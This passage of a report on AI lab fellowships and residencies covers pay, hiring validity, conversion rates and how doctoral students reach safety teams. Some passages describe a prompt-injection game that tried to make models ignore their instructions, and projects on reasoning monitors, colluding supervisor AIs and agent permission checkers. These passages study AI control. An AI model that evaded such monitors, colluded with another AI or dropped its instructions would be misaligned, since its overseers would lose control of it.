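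The pay is $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months, which is one and a half to two and a half times what a safety fellow receives. A Berkeley philosophy student could earn at least two and a half years' doctoral stipend in one semester. Both groups of fellows work for an outside employer and must arrange their own work authorisation, but unlike safety fellows, these fellows use internal tools and normally work in San Francisco.

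### The 2026 Residency

In autumn 2026 Anthropic opened a new Residency for senior people, with applications due by November 22. Like the company's earlier Residency, it recruits newcomers, but the two programs have little else in common besides the name. Anthropic is looking for professors in quantitative subjects, technology company founders and senior (staff-level) engineers who want to move into AI research full time. Applicants do not need a background in machine learning.

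Residents can stay for six weeks, three months or six months, and are paid at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. At the lowest rate, a six-week resident earns about as much as a doctoral student's annual stipend. Anthropic prefers residents to work in its San Francisco offices. It gives them a mentor, time for private study, a computing budget and access to its most advanced models.

The post is also offered in London, with pay equivalent to £265,000 to £375,000 a year. According to Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a job-site summary of that post, applicants speak to a recruiter, take a technical test and discuss research before Anthropic checks their references. Professors who apply therefore have to take the test too.

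Anthropic argues that as models do more of the detailed work, researchers increasingly need to judge which questions are worth pursuing, and that senior people in other fields are often good at this. If so, recent technical training and time to write code, a doctoral student's main advantages over them, may be worth less than in 2025.

In practice, the Residency is closed to doctoral students, but it could still affect them through their advisers. A Berkeley physics professor who spent a summer at Anthropic would come back knowing its researchers and the problems they care about, and could recommend students to them. But Anthropic wants residents to be ready for full-time AI research by the end of the program, and most of its research jobs require moving to San Francisco. A professor who accepted such a job might leave several students looking for a new adviser mid-degree.

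## What a placement tests and what conversion rates show

A placement gives a lab much more time with a candidate than ordinary hiring does. Anthropic's tests and interviews for its October 2025 fellows took just over eight hours, while a four-month fellowship at 40 hours a week is about 680 hours of work. The lab has to fund the placement and provide a mentor, so it is only worthwhile if the lab learns things that a CV and a few interviews would miss.

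### What months of work reveal

Speed is the easiest thing for a mentor to see. A mentor who meets a fellow every week usually knows within a month or so how fast the fellow works and which experiments the fellow ran. A published paper does not show whether the experiments took three weeks or a year, or which author ran them.

It takes longer to judge whether someone chooses good experiments. Interviewers generally set problems they already know how to solve, whereas a researcher may have ten things to try and time for two. Papers mostly describe the ideas that worked, but a mentor also hears about the ideas the fellow abandoned and how long that took.

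Mentors also see what someone does after a failure, as Colin Raffel's mentors did at Google Brain. In an interview, candidates choose which failure to describe.

Future colleagues also find out whether they can reuse the newcomer's code, and whether the person asks for help before losing a week.

A placement can still make a good researcher look like a bad one if the project is unlucky, and four months is often long enough for only one project. A mentor who proposed the project may not be the best person to judge whether it failed because of the idea or the fellow.

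Employers pay attention to papers, and luck plays a part in who benefits. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. They compared authors whose papers ICLR accepted with similar authors whose papers received similar referee ratings but were not accepted. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs.

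A lab that hosts a promising student can learn about them before other employers can, much as a company can know more about its own researchers than the rest of the market does. Wu's *Reveal or Conceal?* matched the careers of more than 40,000 computer scientists with PhDs to their papers and patent applications. Those who published at conferences were twice as likely to move to a top technology company in the next year as similar co-workers who did not. But companies often filed patent applications on the better papers, and for 18 months only the current employer knew about the filing.

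### How well hiring methods predict performance

Psychologists who study hiring measure a method's validity, which is the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores predict nothing, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. Most studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings.

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 paper was the standard summary of how well hiring methods predict job performance for two decades. It ranked work samples, in which candidates do a small piece of the job, above every other method in the table below. In 2022, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, lowered many of the estimates and ranked structured interviews first. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers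 on a fixed scale.

The last column below shows the chance that the higher-scoring of two candidates is also the better performer, calculated from the revised validity. The calculation assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, revised | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
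| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

Even the best single method is wrong about a third of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss. Combining methods helps. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated an average validity of 0.47 across all combinations of one to five common methods.

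Most of the revision comes from how researchers correct for range restriction. An employer can measure job performance only among the people it hired. If it hired them for their high test scores, those scores will be close together, and the test will seem to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and performance upwards. When an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test alone, the adjustment is about 67%. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had usually chosen in some other way. For those studies, the right adjustment is generally under 10%. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had often applied a large adjustment to both kinds of study.

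Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, disagree, arguing that most studies of existing employees do need a correction. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the new ranking corrects some methods and not others, so a gap between two methods may come from the correction. They also think it is confusing to rank interviews, which can measure many traits, against tests of a single trait.

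Sackett, Berry and colleagues replied to the 2023 critics in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, using data from a large US government testing programme. An older set of studies had implied that applicants' scores varied about 50% more than employees' scores. A newer set of similar size implied only 6%, which supports a small correction. They also agreed that employers should use the averages as a rough guide, not as an estimate for their own company.

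The exact order of the methods is therefore uncertain, but structured interviews do clearly better than unstructured ones in both the old and new estimates. A short research conversation with a team lead, such as the 15-minute one in Anthropic's 2025 process, is probably a weak test unless the lead asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers consistently.

None of these figures measures a placement. The closest method in the older literature is the job tryout, which has a reported validity of 0.44. That number comes from a 1972 technical report on the petroleum industry, and Sackett and colleagues left it out of their ranking because they could not tell how the figure was calculated. Work samples are the next closest, but they usually last hours rather than months, and 53 of the 54 studies behind the revised estimate tested people who already had the job.

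Results from ordinary jobs may not apply to researchers. Labs choose among people who have mostly done well in demanding degrees, so general ability tests may not distinguish well between them. A supervisor's rating may not reflect the value of a strange idea that works two years later. If the same person mentors a fellow and later rates them as an employee, a high correlation between the two assessments may partly show that the mentor's opinion has not changed.

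Studies of doctoral students give some more direct evidence. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* reports that scores on the GRE, a standard admissions test, moderately predicted grades but did not predict how many first-author papers students published. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, found no link between students' later productivity and their test scores, grades, research experience or interview ratings. But students who published several first-author papers had received stronger ratings from their recommendation letter writers. This fits the idea that people who have worked with a researcher know more about them than people who have interviewed them. However, all the students had already been admitted, so the narrower range of scores and ratings among them (range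 restriction) may have hidden the value of the other measures.

Sackett and colleagues add that work samples and knowledge tests do not suit jobs where people learn the skills after they start. This is a good argument for residencies that take beginners, because the lab can teach a physicist machine learning before judging how well they do it.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a placement could add to an interview. The numbers in this example are invented.

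Suppose a lab interviews 1,000 candidates, 200 of whom would be strong hires. The interview passes 70% of the strong candidates and 30% of the others. If everyone who passed then did a placement, mentors would recommend 85% of the strong candidates among them and 15% of the others.

| Stage | Strong candidates left | Other candidates left | Chance that a remaining candidate is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
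| Before the interview | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After passing the interview | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| After a recommendation from the mentor | 119 | 36 | 77% |

Multiplying odds gives the same result. The candidate starts with odds of being strong of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Passing the interview multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, and a recommendation multiplies them by 0.85/0.15, or 5.67. The final odds are about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance. A candidate who passes the interview but gets no recommendation has a 9% chance of being strong.

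This calculation assumes that the mentor and the interviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both overrate people who speak confidently, weak candidates who passed the interview will also be more likely to impress the mentor. If mentors recommend 30% of these weak candidates instead of 15%, the chance that a recommended candidate is strong falls from 77% to 62%.

The lab also turns away 60 strong candidates at the interview, almost three times as many as the 21 whom mentors fail to recommend. A placement cannot correct the lab's mistakes in choosing who gets one.

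### When a placement is worth the cost

An Anthropic safety fellow's stipend and research budget total roughly $125,000 over four months. If a mentor spends five hours a week on the fellow and the lab values that time at $500 an hour (both figures are invented), the sum rises to almost $170,000.

Suppose also that a strong hire is worth $1 million to the lab after salary, and a poor hire costs it $500,000. Hiring everyone who passes the interview would gain the lab an average of $53,000 per person. Giving all of them a placement first, and hiring only those whom mentors recommend, would gain an average of $266,000 per person placed, or $96,000 after the cost of the placement. The lab should therefore run the placement, although it gains only $43,000 more per person.

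A lab does better by hiring directly if a poor hire costs it less than about $420,000. Placements therefore make most sense when a poor hire would be hard to remove or could do a lot of damage. They also make more sense if the lab wants the research anyway. Anthropic, for example, used one fellow's work on jailbreaks in its safeguards, so that placement gave it useful research as well as information about a candidate.

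A placement is worth much less when the lab already thinks a candidate is probably strong. If the candidate starts with an 80% chance of being strong, passing the interview raises it to 90%. A bad report from the mentor would then lower it to 62%, but with the original values the lab should still hire the person. Since neither a good nor a bad report would change the decision, the lab does not need the information from a placement. OpenAI's advice that established AI researchers should apply directly for jobs makes sense for this reason.

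### Four percentages from one cohort

Labs describe their hiring results in different ways, which can change how successful a programme looks. Suppose 20 people complete a fellowship, ten receive an offer and seven accept. The lab hires 35 researchers that year, including those seven.

| Rate | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer rate | Share of participants who receive a full-time offer | 10 of 20 | 50% |
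| Acceptance rate | Share of those offers that participants accept | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Conversion rate | Share of participants whom the lab hires full time | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Share of all hires | Share of the lab's new hires who came through the programme | 7 of 35 | 20% |

The conversion rate is the offer rate multiplied by the acceptance rate. It is the most useful of the four for a student who wants to know how often participants end up at the lab. The share of all hires measures how much the lab depends on the programme, and it can rise simply because the lab hires fewer people in other ways.

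A conversion rate also depends on which participants are counted. Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that places student researchers in companies, reported that partner companies had hired 46% of the former interns who now worked in the private sector. The figure excludes those who went to universities or the government, so the rate among all former interns was probably lower. According to Mitacs, only 27% of former interns answered the survey, and those who got jobs may have been more likely to reply.

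### Uncertainty in small cohorts

OpenAI hired all six of its autumn 2018 Fellows, but six people are too few to show that the programme's underlying hiring rate was close to 100%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with a result. The usual textbook formula doesn't work here because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate, so an observed rate of 100% gives an interval with no width.

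The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It includes every possible rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the possible rate. For six of six, the lower limit is 6 ÷ (6 + 1.96²), or 61%, so the result is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 61% to 100%.

Anthropic reported that over 40% of its first cohort joined full time, and it had planned for 10 to 15 fellows. If, for illustration, five of 12 fellows joined, the interval would run from about 19% to 68%, which overlaps with the interval for OpenAI's Fellows.

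Larger cohorts narrow the interval. If 70 of 200 fellows joined, the rate would be 35%, with an interval of 29% to 42%. The apparent decline from over 40% in the first cohort to over 35% across past cohorts could therefore easily be due to chance.

These intervals are calculated as if each participant's outcome were independent of the others. But if a team has only three vacancies, one fellow's success makes another's less likely. Next year's result also depends heavily on the budget. Companies can choose which results to publish. OpenAI gave an exact count for the class it hired in full, but not for the previous one.

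### Why the published rates do not rank the programmes

| Programme | Published result | What it measures | Who took part, and on what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain Residency, first class | "Many" stayed; probably at most 20 of 27 | Conversion, upper limit only | Graduates from many fields, as employees |
| OpenAI Fellows, autumn 2018 | 6 of 6 | Conversion | Newcomers to AI, inside research teams |
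| OpenAI Residency | "Very high", but below 100% | Conversion | Newcomers to AI, as employees |
| Anthropic Fellows, earlier cohorts | 25–50% | Offers | Technical people from many fields, not as employees |
| Anthropic Fellows, past cohorts by autumn 2026 | Over 35% | Conversion | The same |

OpenAI's programmes have higher conversion rates in this table than Anthropic's, but they admitted different people, so the rates don't show which lab's programmes are better routes to a job. OpenAI favoured Fellows who could join full time afterwards, which would raise its rate even if the lab learned nothing from the placement. Anthropic has admitted at least one doctoral student, who might have wanted to return to university before taking a job.

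Employment status also matters, because a manager who wants to keep a resident can see exactly which job the person would do, while an external fellow's mentor has to recommend someone most of the team may hardly know.

Newer cohorts have also had less time to produce hires. A Stanford student who does a fellowship in their fourth year and joins Anthropic after graduating would not count as a hire for about two years. Conversion rates that Anthropic calculates soon after a cohort finishes will not include these later hires.

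A higher conversion rate does not mean that a programme is a better test. If a lab hires everyone in the programme, the trial has not kept anyone out, and the lab might have done just as well by hiring them at the start. A lab that takes more risks on unusual applicants will probably hire a smaller share of participants and learn more about each of them.

### Do internships change where doctoral students work?

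Even a reliable conversion rate would not show how many participants would have joined the lab without the programme. Most new computer science PhDs took industry jobs long before the current boom. *Career Transitions and Trajectories* (2018), a study of about 10,000 people who graduated between the 1970s and 2015, put the average at 57% a year. Big technology companies employed a much smaller share. Miserocchi and colleagues found that 5% of the PhD graduates in their data worked at one of the six top companies three years after graduating in 2005, and that the share had risen to 11% by 2020.

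The most detailed comparison of doctoral interns with other students comes from biomedicine. *Development and assessment of a sustainable PhD internship program* (Brandt, Whittington and colleagues, 2025) compares 107 interns at the University of North Carolina with 499 students who graduated in the same years without doing an internship. The interns had spent 160 hours at a company or other organisation, usually near the end of the degree.

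| First position after the degree | Interns | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit sector | 63% | 31% |
| Academia | 28% | 54% |
| Postdoctoral post, in any sector | 36% | 57% |

Interns were twice as likely to start in the for-profit sector, but the internship may not have caused all of that difference. The students chose to apply, needed their adviser's support and were already more likely to want a company job.

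Brandt and colleagues partly addressed this by checking whether people's first jobs matched the career interests they had stated earlier. Among graduate students, 39% of interns and 23% of others got an exact match. After the researchers adjusted for how many interests each person had listed and whether they were a student or a postdoc, the odds of a match were 2.99 times as high for interns (95% confidence interval 1.48 to 6.06). The timing of the surveys weakens this result. Some people stated their interests just before an internship and others on entering the programme, and students close to graduating usually have a clearer idea of what job they want.

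Hosts used the internships to look for staff. Of those who answered a survey, 73% said they were highly likely to offer their intern a job after graduation. Because this figure measures intentions, it is weaker evidence than an actual offer rate.

The North Carolina internships did not seem to slow students down. Interns took 67.1 months to finish their degrees, compared with 69.3 months for others, and published about as many papers. *A cross-institutional analysis of the effects of broadening trainee professional development* also found no difference in time to degree across several universities. These results may not apply to a 24-week post at Google, because the North Carolina internships took only about a month of full-time work, and advisers there were less willing to support three-month ones.

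Longer industry involvement during a doctorate seems to have some effect on careers. In France, the Cifre programme subsidises employers that hire doctoral students for up to three years to do their thesis research. *The impact of CIFRE programme into early careers of PhD graduates* compared participants with similar graduates who had not taken part, and found some evidence that participants earned more three years after the degree. In Italy, *Industry-funding for Ph.D. students* used a survey sent to 23,500 people and found that private funding steered students towards jobs in business. Both studies can adjust only for differences the researchers measured, and a student's existing wish to work in industry is hard to measure.

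A lab could get a better answer from its own records by comparing applicants it narrowly admitted with those it narrowly rejected, much as Miserocchi and colleagues did with conference papers. Applicants near the cutoff should be fairly similar, so a large difference in where they worked three years later would probably come from the programme. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published such a comparison.

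## How placements lead doctoral students to safety teams

A placement can bring a doctoral student into a safety team by changing what the student works on (treatment) or by helping a lab find someone who was already working on safety (selection). The student's earlier papers help to distinguish the two. If placements often changed people's direction, many members of safety teams would have worked on something else before they first came to a lab. The Berkeley and Stanford students whose careers are easiest to trace had mostly started on safety, or something close to it, at university.

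### Asking applicants about safety

Some programmes require applicants to care about safety. Anthropic asks for this motivation in its calls for safety fellows. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, a page on which OpenAI researchers offer to supervise outside projects, lists "genuine interest in AI safety" as essential. Google's student posts and OpenAI's Residency have no such requirement, and neither did the Google Brain Residency.

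Requiring applicants to write about their motives mostly selects people who are already interested in safety. Alex Cloud, one of the fellows behind the subliminal learning paper, had already done safety research in MATS when he came to Anthropic. The requirement may lead a few applicants to read about safety research and find that they like it, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Students face the same question when they apply for permanent jobs. Google DeepMind's technical safety team looks for people who think that AI as capable as humans could come soon and might threaten humanity's survival. The team finds this hard to judge from a CV, so applicants who have never worked on such risks need to explain why they want to switch. Explaining this is much easier for applicants who have spent a few months on a safety project, even with an outside mentor.

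### Who chooses the topic

The host or mentor usually proposes the project or narrows the choice, so a student may spend months on a subject they would not have picked. Erdem Biyik, for example, finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2022 and works on robots that learn from human feedback. As a Google intern in 2021, he adapted his methods to recommender systems, according to the *Our People* page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research centre at Berkeley. After his doctorate he took a postdoc at Berkeley and became a professor at the University of Southern California. Robotics is still his main field, so the internship does not seem to have changed the direction of his career.

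Mentors have similar influence over safety projects. Most MATS fellows in the OpenAI group work on projects that fit into a mentor's current research. At Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini was one of two mentors on the project in which fellows built AI agents to find weaknesses in smart contracts. Carlini has spent his career finding ways to break machine learning systems, so the project was close to his own work.

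A student from another field could change direction this way, but matching applicants with mentors makes a large change less likely. This is because the OpenAI mentors care more about whether an applicant shares their specific interests than about a broad interest in safety.

Whether the student works inside the lab also matters. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety team, generally lets its members choose their own projects if they convince him that the work is useful. He favours research that Google can eventually use in its systems, or that needs a lab's models and computing power. If an important project meets neither criterion, he is more likely to suggest an outside collaboration or mentoring through MATS. Outside students therefore see less of the team's main work but can more easily continue their projects on campus.

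No published study appears to have examined whether AI internships change doctoral students' research topics. The biomedical, French and Italian studies of placements tracked people's jobs and earnings instead. Researchers could compare the topics of students' papers before and after an internship with those of similar students who stayed on campus. They would have to exclude papers from the internship itself, since the host influenced their topics.

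### Models, computing power and papers

Access to a lab's models is one of the main attractions of a permanent safety job. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explains why he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic that March. He had also considered starting a security non-profit and, briefly, applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of its most advanced models before their release.

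Short placements, especially external fellowships, provide less of this. But a four-month Anthropic fellowship comes with roughly $60,000 for computing, enough for experiments that many advisers could not fund. This money could make safety research possible for a student whose adviser has no grant for it, though it does not explain any of the careers described below.

Papers are useful for longer because a student can show them to any employer. Tomek Korbak and Micah Carroll, two of the OpenAI mentors, write on their MATS page that an ideal project ends with a paper submitted to a leading machine learning conference. The labs' external fellowships have a similar aim. But a doctoral student can also write a good safety paper at university, and most of the people below did so before joining a lab.

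### The mentor's recommendation

A mentor's opinion counts most on the mentor's own team, where colleagues know how much to trust it. The best evidence that mentors' recommendations matter is that Anthropic's Alignment Science team hires so many former fellows. However, the team would hire about as many if it simply read the fellows' papers and chose the best authors.

Mentors can also leave. Anthropic listed Joe Benton as a potential mentor for its May and July 2026 cohorts. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that he left at the end of August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The July cohort was then about six weeks into its four months. It is unclear whether Benton was supervising anyone, but a fellow who lost their mentor would have had to find someone else to recommend them.

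### Seven students who joined the labs

Carlini's doctoral research at Berkeley was already about robustness. In *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, Carlini (2018) developed ways to alter an input slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it, and used them to break 14 of other researchers' proposed defences. He also showed that a barely noticeable change to a recording could make a speech recognition system transcribe it as any chosen phrase.

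Before graduating, Carlini also worked with Úlfar Erlingsson of Google Brain on whether language models memorise private information. They put a made-up secret into the training text and measured how much more probability the model assigned to it than to similar random strings. Google later used the test on Smart Compose, Gmail's sentence-completion feature. Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018, and neither his thesis nor his account of his career mentions an internship there. He may have had one, but Google would have seen how he worked from the joint project alone.

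Eric Wallace held research internships at Google DeepMind, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) before joining OpenAI in November 2023, according to The Org's *Eric Wallace*. A student biography from USENIX, which runs a major computer security conference, says that he wanted to make language models more robust, secure and private. The University of Pennsylvania's *Eric Wallace (OpenAI)* describes his work at OpenAI in 2026 the same way.

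Wallace has been interested in robustness since at least 2019, when he and colleagues, including one at AI2, found short phrases that make a language model give a particular answer whatever text follows. An early placement may therefore have shaped his topic, but it was at a non-profit institute. By 2021 he was working with Carlini and other Google researchers on a way to make a model reproduce text from its training data. ML Anthology's *Wallace, Eric* lists a 2023 joint paper on whether models gradually forget such text. At OpenAI he led work on teaching models to follow trusted instructions over conflicting text from less trusted sources. He would count as a non-joiner in Google's conversion rate, even if the internship helped him get the job at OpenAI.

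Collin Burns was a doctoral student at Berkeley with Jacob Steinhardt. In 2022 Burns and colleagues published a method for finding which statements a language model internally represents as true, without first telling it which ones are. He then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team and led its 2023 paper on how well a powerful model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Both papers concern how to get reliable answers from a model when people cannot check them. Burns is not known to have had a placement at OpenAI before taking the job, but Steinhardt had worked there.

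Carroll's unfinished Berkeley doctorate covers how AI systems can influence or manipulate people, including through recommendations and as a side effect of training. He too has no known earlier placement at OpenAI.

Shah's change of direction is the clearest of the seven. According to CHAI, he started his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, in which a computer writes programs to fit a description. He joined the centre in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. He finished in 2020 and went to DeepMind. He therefore changed direction while at Berkeley, and no placement at DeepMind is known.

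Sam Toyer worked on satellite data, planning and human pose recognition as an undergraduate in Australia. At Berkeley he studied how AI agents can work out and follow people's preferences. He also helped create an online game in which players write instructions to protect a virtual account and try to break into other players' accounts. Players tried more than 100,000 times to make a language model ignore its instructions. Toyer joined OpenAI's model safety team in 2024. His co-author Olivia Watkins, another Berkeley doctoral student, joined OpenAI at about the same time.

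Alex Tamkin, the only one of the seven from Stanford, joined Anthropic in 2023. He has no known placement there, but he had already written with two of his future colleagues, Jack Clark and Deep Ganguli. In 2021 he was first author of a paper with them and one other researcher on the abilities and social effects of large language models, based on a workshop about GPT-3. At Anthropic he has studied how people use the company's models, which is on the edge of what this report counts as safety work.

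| Person | Research before the job | Placement at the first lab to hire them | First lab job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini (Berkeley) | Attacks on neural networks | Unclear; joint research with a Google employee | Google Brain, 2018 |
| Rohin Shah (Berkeley) | Program synthesis, then alignment | None known | DeepMind, after finishing in 2020 |
| Collin Burns (Berkeley) | Finding what a model represents as true | None known | OpenAI, by 2023 |
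| Alex Tamkin (Stanford) | Language models and their social effects | None known | Anthropic, 2023 |
| Eric Wallace (Berkeley) | Robustness and privacy | None known; internship at Google | OpenAI, 2023 |
| Sam Toyer (Berkeley) | Human preferences; attacks on instructions | None known | OpenAI, 2024 |
| Micah Carroll (Berkeley) | Alignment and manipulation | None known | OpenAI, while on leave from the doctorate |

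### Selection or treatment?

These cases fit a selection effect much better than a treatment effect. All seven people had worked on safety or a related problem before a frontier lab hired them, and none has a confirmed placement at the first frontier lab to hire them. For several, an adviser or a joint paper provided the connection that a placement is meant to create.

Seven chosen careers cannot show how often placements lead students to safety teams. They are easy to trace because these people became known for safety work. They would not include a student who changed topic during a Google internship and then quietly joined a safety team, or an intern who cared about safety but went to work on advertising. Short biographies also leave out internships, so "none known" may sometimes be wrong.

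At least six of the seven joined a lab before Anthropic's fellowship began in March 2025, so they could not have used it. Their careers are better evidence of how students reached safety teams when few programmes were open to outsiders.

CHAI provides a slightly better sample because its alumni page includes people who did not go to a frontier lab. The version used here seems to date from 2024. It lists 15 former Berkeley doctoral students, counting some who had not yet finished:

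| Where they worked | Number |
|---|---|
| Non-profit AI safety organisations | 5 |
| Google DeepMind or OpenAI | 4 |
| Universities, as professors | 3 |
| Other companies | 3 |

Only about a quarter of those listed had gone to a frontier lab, even though the centre is devoted to safety. The four were Shah, Toyer, Watkins and Michael Dennis, and CHAI names a safety team for only Shah and Toyer. The list may be incomplete.

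A placement can influence where a student works next without changing their topic. Someone who has worked on alignment for four years at Berkeley might go to a lab, a university or a non-profit, and a good summer at Google could settle the choice. Comparing papers from before and after the placement would miss this effect. It may well be larger than the effect on topic for doctoral students at Berkeley and Stanford, who can already write a thesis on safety. A former physicist or musician has more room to change topic, as Colin Raffel did at Google Brain.

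### Former students as mentors

Some former Berkeley and Stanford students now supervise newer researchers. Anthropic named 15 potential mentors for its May and July 2026 cohorts, and at least five had been doctoral students at Berkeley (Carlini, Burns and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein) or Stanford (Tamkin and Sam Bowman). Carlini had planned to stay at Anthropic only a year. He was still representing the company in 2026, when Willison noted in *12 posts tagged “nicholas-carlini”* that he and two colleagues were reportedly meeting US Commerce Department officials.

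The process can sustain itself. A former student joins a lab, becomes a mentor and proposes projects in a field they know. Applicants with experience in that field are the easiest to supervise, so they tend to get the placements. The mentor can then recommend the best of them for jobs, and some of those hired become mentors themselves.

Mentoring also happens through internships and outside collaborations. In summer 2023, while still at Google, Carlini and a colleague mentored a doctoral student from the University of Washington on the security of language models. In the year to early 2025, about ten members of Google DeepMind's safety team, which Shah led with Berkeley's Anca Dragan, did substantial mentoring outside the company. They supervised around 50 researchers, who produced about 25 papers.

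Sometimes the connection comes through a university adviser instead. Steinhardt helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a doctoral student at Stanford, then worked at OpenAI before becoming a professor at Berkeley, where he supervised Burns. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* calls his OpenAI post a postdoc, which would make it a temporary research job much like a placement. SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), a speaker biography from a Singapore conference on AI, calls him a former research scientist there.

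This probably gives Berkeley and Stanford students some advantage, since they are more likely to share a field or an acquaintance with a mentor. The advantage should be smaller at Anthropic, which admits fellows before matching them with mentors. It may also be small in the OpenAI group at MATS, where only one of the 18 mentors, Carroll, mentions either university in his biography. Another mentor in that group, Xiangyu Qi, was at Princeton when an OpenAI grant supported his work on safety training. OpenAI later hired him, so people from other universities can go through the same process.

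### MATS, a route outside the labs

MATS grew out of an initiative for students at Stanford and now runs its main programme in Berkeley. It works much like Anthropic's fellowship but does not belong to a lab. Its mentors come from several labs, non-profits and universities, so fellows are not being assessed for a job at a single employer.

The OpenAI group offers projects on overseeing AI agents, interpretability, security and resistance to attacks. One suggested project is an automatic checker that decides whether to grant a coding agent's request for wider permissions. Another would test whether two AI systems start to collude when one is meant to supervise the other. Some projects would build tests from records of how people use OpenAI's products, but it is unclear how an outside fellow would get access to those records.

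Korbak and Carroll's projects are mainly about monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check it for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. One suggested project would therefore train agents to write reasoning that is easier to monitor, and another would force them to write out more of their reasoning. A third would build monitors that can look up more information and question the agent they are watching.

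Both placements let a doctoral student include the resulting paper in the thesis, so the work counts towards the degree and an adviser can agree to it more easily. But the mentor has a say in the topic, so it helps to check early that the adviser and thesis committee will accept it. A Berkeley student working on AI oversight should have little trouble, but a student writing about robot hardware would find it hard to justify a chapter on monitoring language models.

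Research experience helps with admission, but OpenAI's mentors do not require a background in machine learning for every project. For more conceptual work, such as studying how a model should behave or how AI might concentrate power, they accept strong writing and analysis instead. These projects could suit a Stanford philosophy student who would have little chance of getting a research internship at Google.

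Daniel Filan, a Berkeley doctoral student under Stuart Russell, has worked on understanding how trained models function. CHAI lists him as a research manager at MATS. The programme therefore offers safety jobs of its own, as well as a way to meet people who hire for the labs.

### Do the labs absorb the field?

The objection to these programmes is that they bring safety researchers, and the questions they study, under the influence of the companies they ought to be checking. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a strong version of the argument about staff in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026). He asks lab employees whether they want to be part of a race that may end in catastrophe. He thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their aim of releasing the next model.

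Bengio's argument that safety-minded employees should leave the labs also applies to fellowships and internships, though he does not discuss them. If he is right, a programme that trains more such people for lab jobs moves them in the wrong direction. Each student who joins a lab also leaves one fewer for universities and independent evaluators. Bengio concedes that lab staff have information and resources that outsiders lack. He also has an interest in the outcome because he runs LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and would like some of these people to work there. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, so it can probably afford to hire them.

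Benton's move to METR supports part of the argument. Benton writes that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the risks of what they were building but felt trapped in a race. He thinks competition makes every company spend too little on safety. He also worries that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, which is a good reason to have capable researchers outside the labs.

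Supporters usually reply that the programmes also help the rest of the field. Most of Anthropic's fellows have produced papers, and anyone can use the tracing tool that two of them helped to build. The subliminal learning result matters to any company that trains one model on another's output. Anthropic also says it has supported many fellows who went on to safety work at other organisations. In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it reported that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. Up to 60% had not, although some of them may have returned to their studies. The safety team at Google DeepMind makes a similar claim about people it has mentored, many of whom now work at Anthropic or OpenAI, or outside the labs at the UK's AI Security Institute.

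Open publication reduces concerns about secrecy more than concerns about who sets the research agenda. Anyone can read a fellow's paper, but lab staff usually proposed the question, and they are unlikely to propose a study of whether their employer should stop training larger models. A lab can also become less open over time. Carlini writes that getting papers approved at Google became considerably harder in the years before he left, and that he could publish only by forcing his papers through the approval process. He expected more freedom at Anthropic, but admits that he received some special treatment. This problem affects external fellows less because they mainly use public models.

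How many researchers a programme takes from the rest of the field depends on what its participants would have done otherwise. A software engineer who leaves a games company for a fellowship adds a person to safety research, even if Anthropic later hires them. A Berkeley student already writing a thesis on alignment would probably have stayed in the field, so when a lab hires that student, a university or non-profit may lose a researcher. Bengio's objection is therefore stronger for doctoral students at Berkeley and Stanford than for the mid-career newcomers Anthropic originally had in mind.

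## How the hiring boom of 2022–2025 changed the channels

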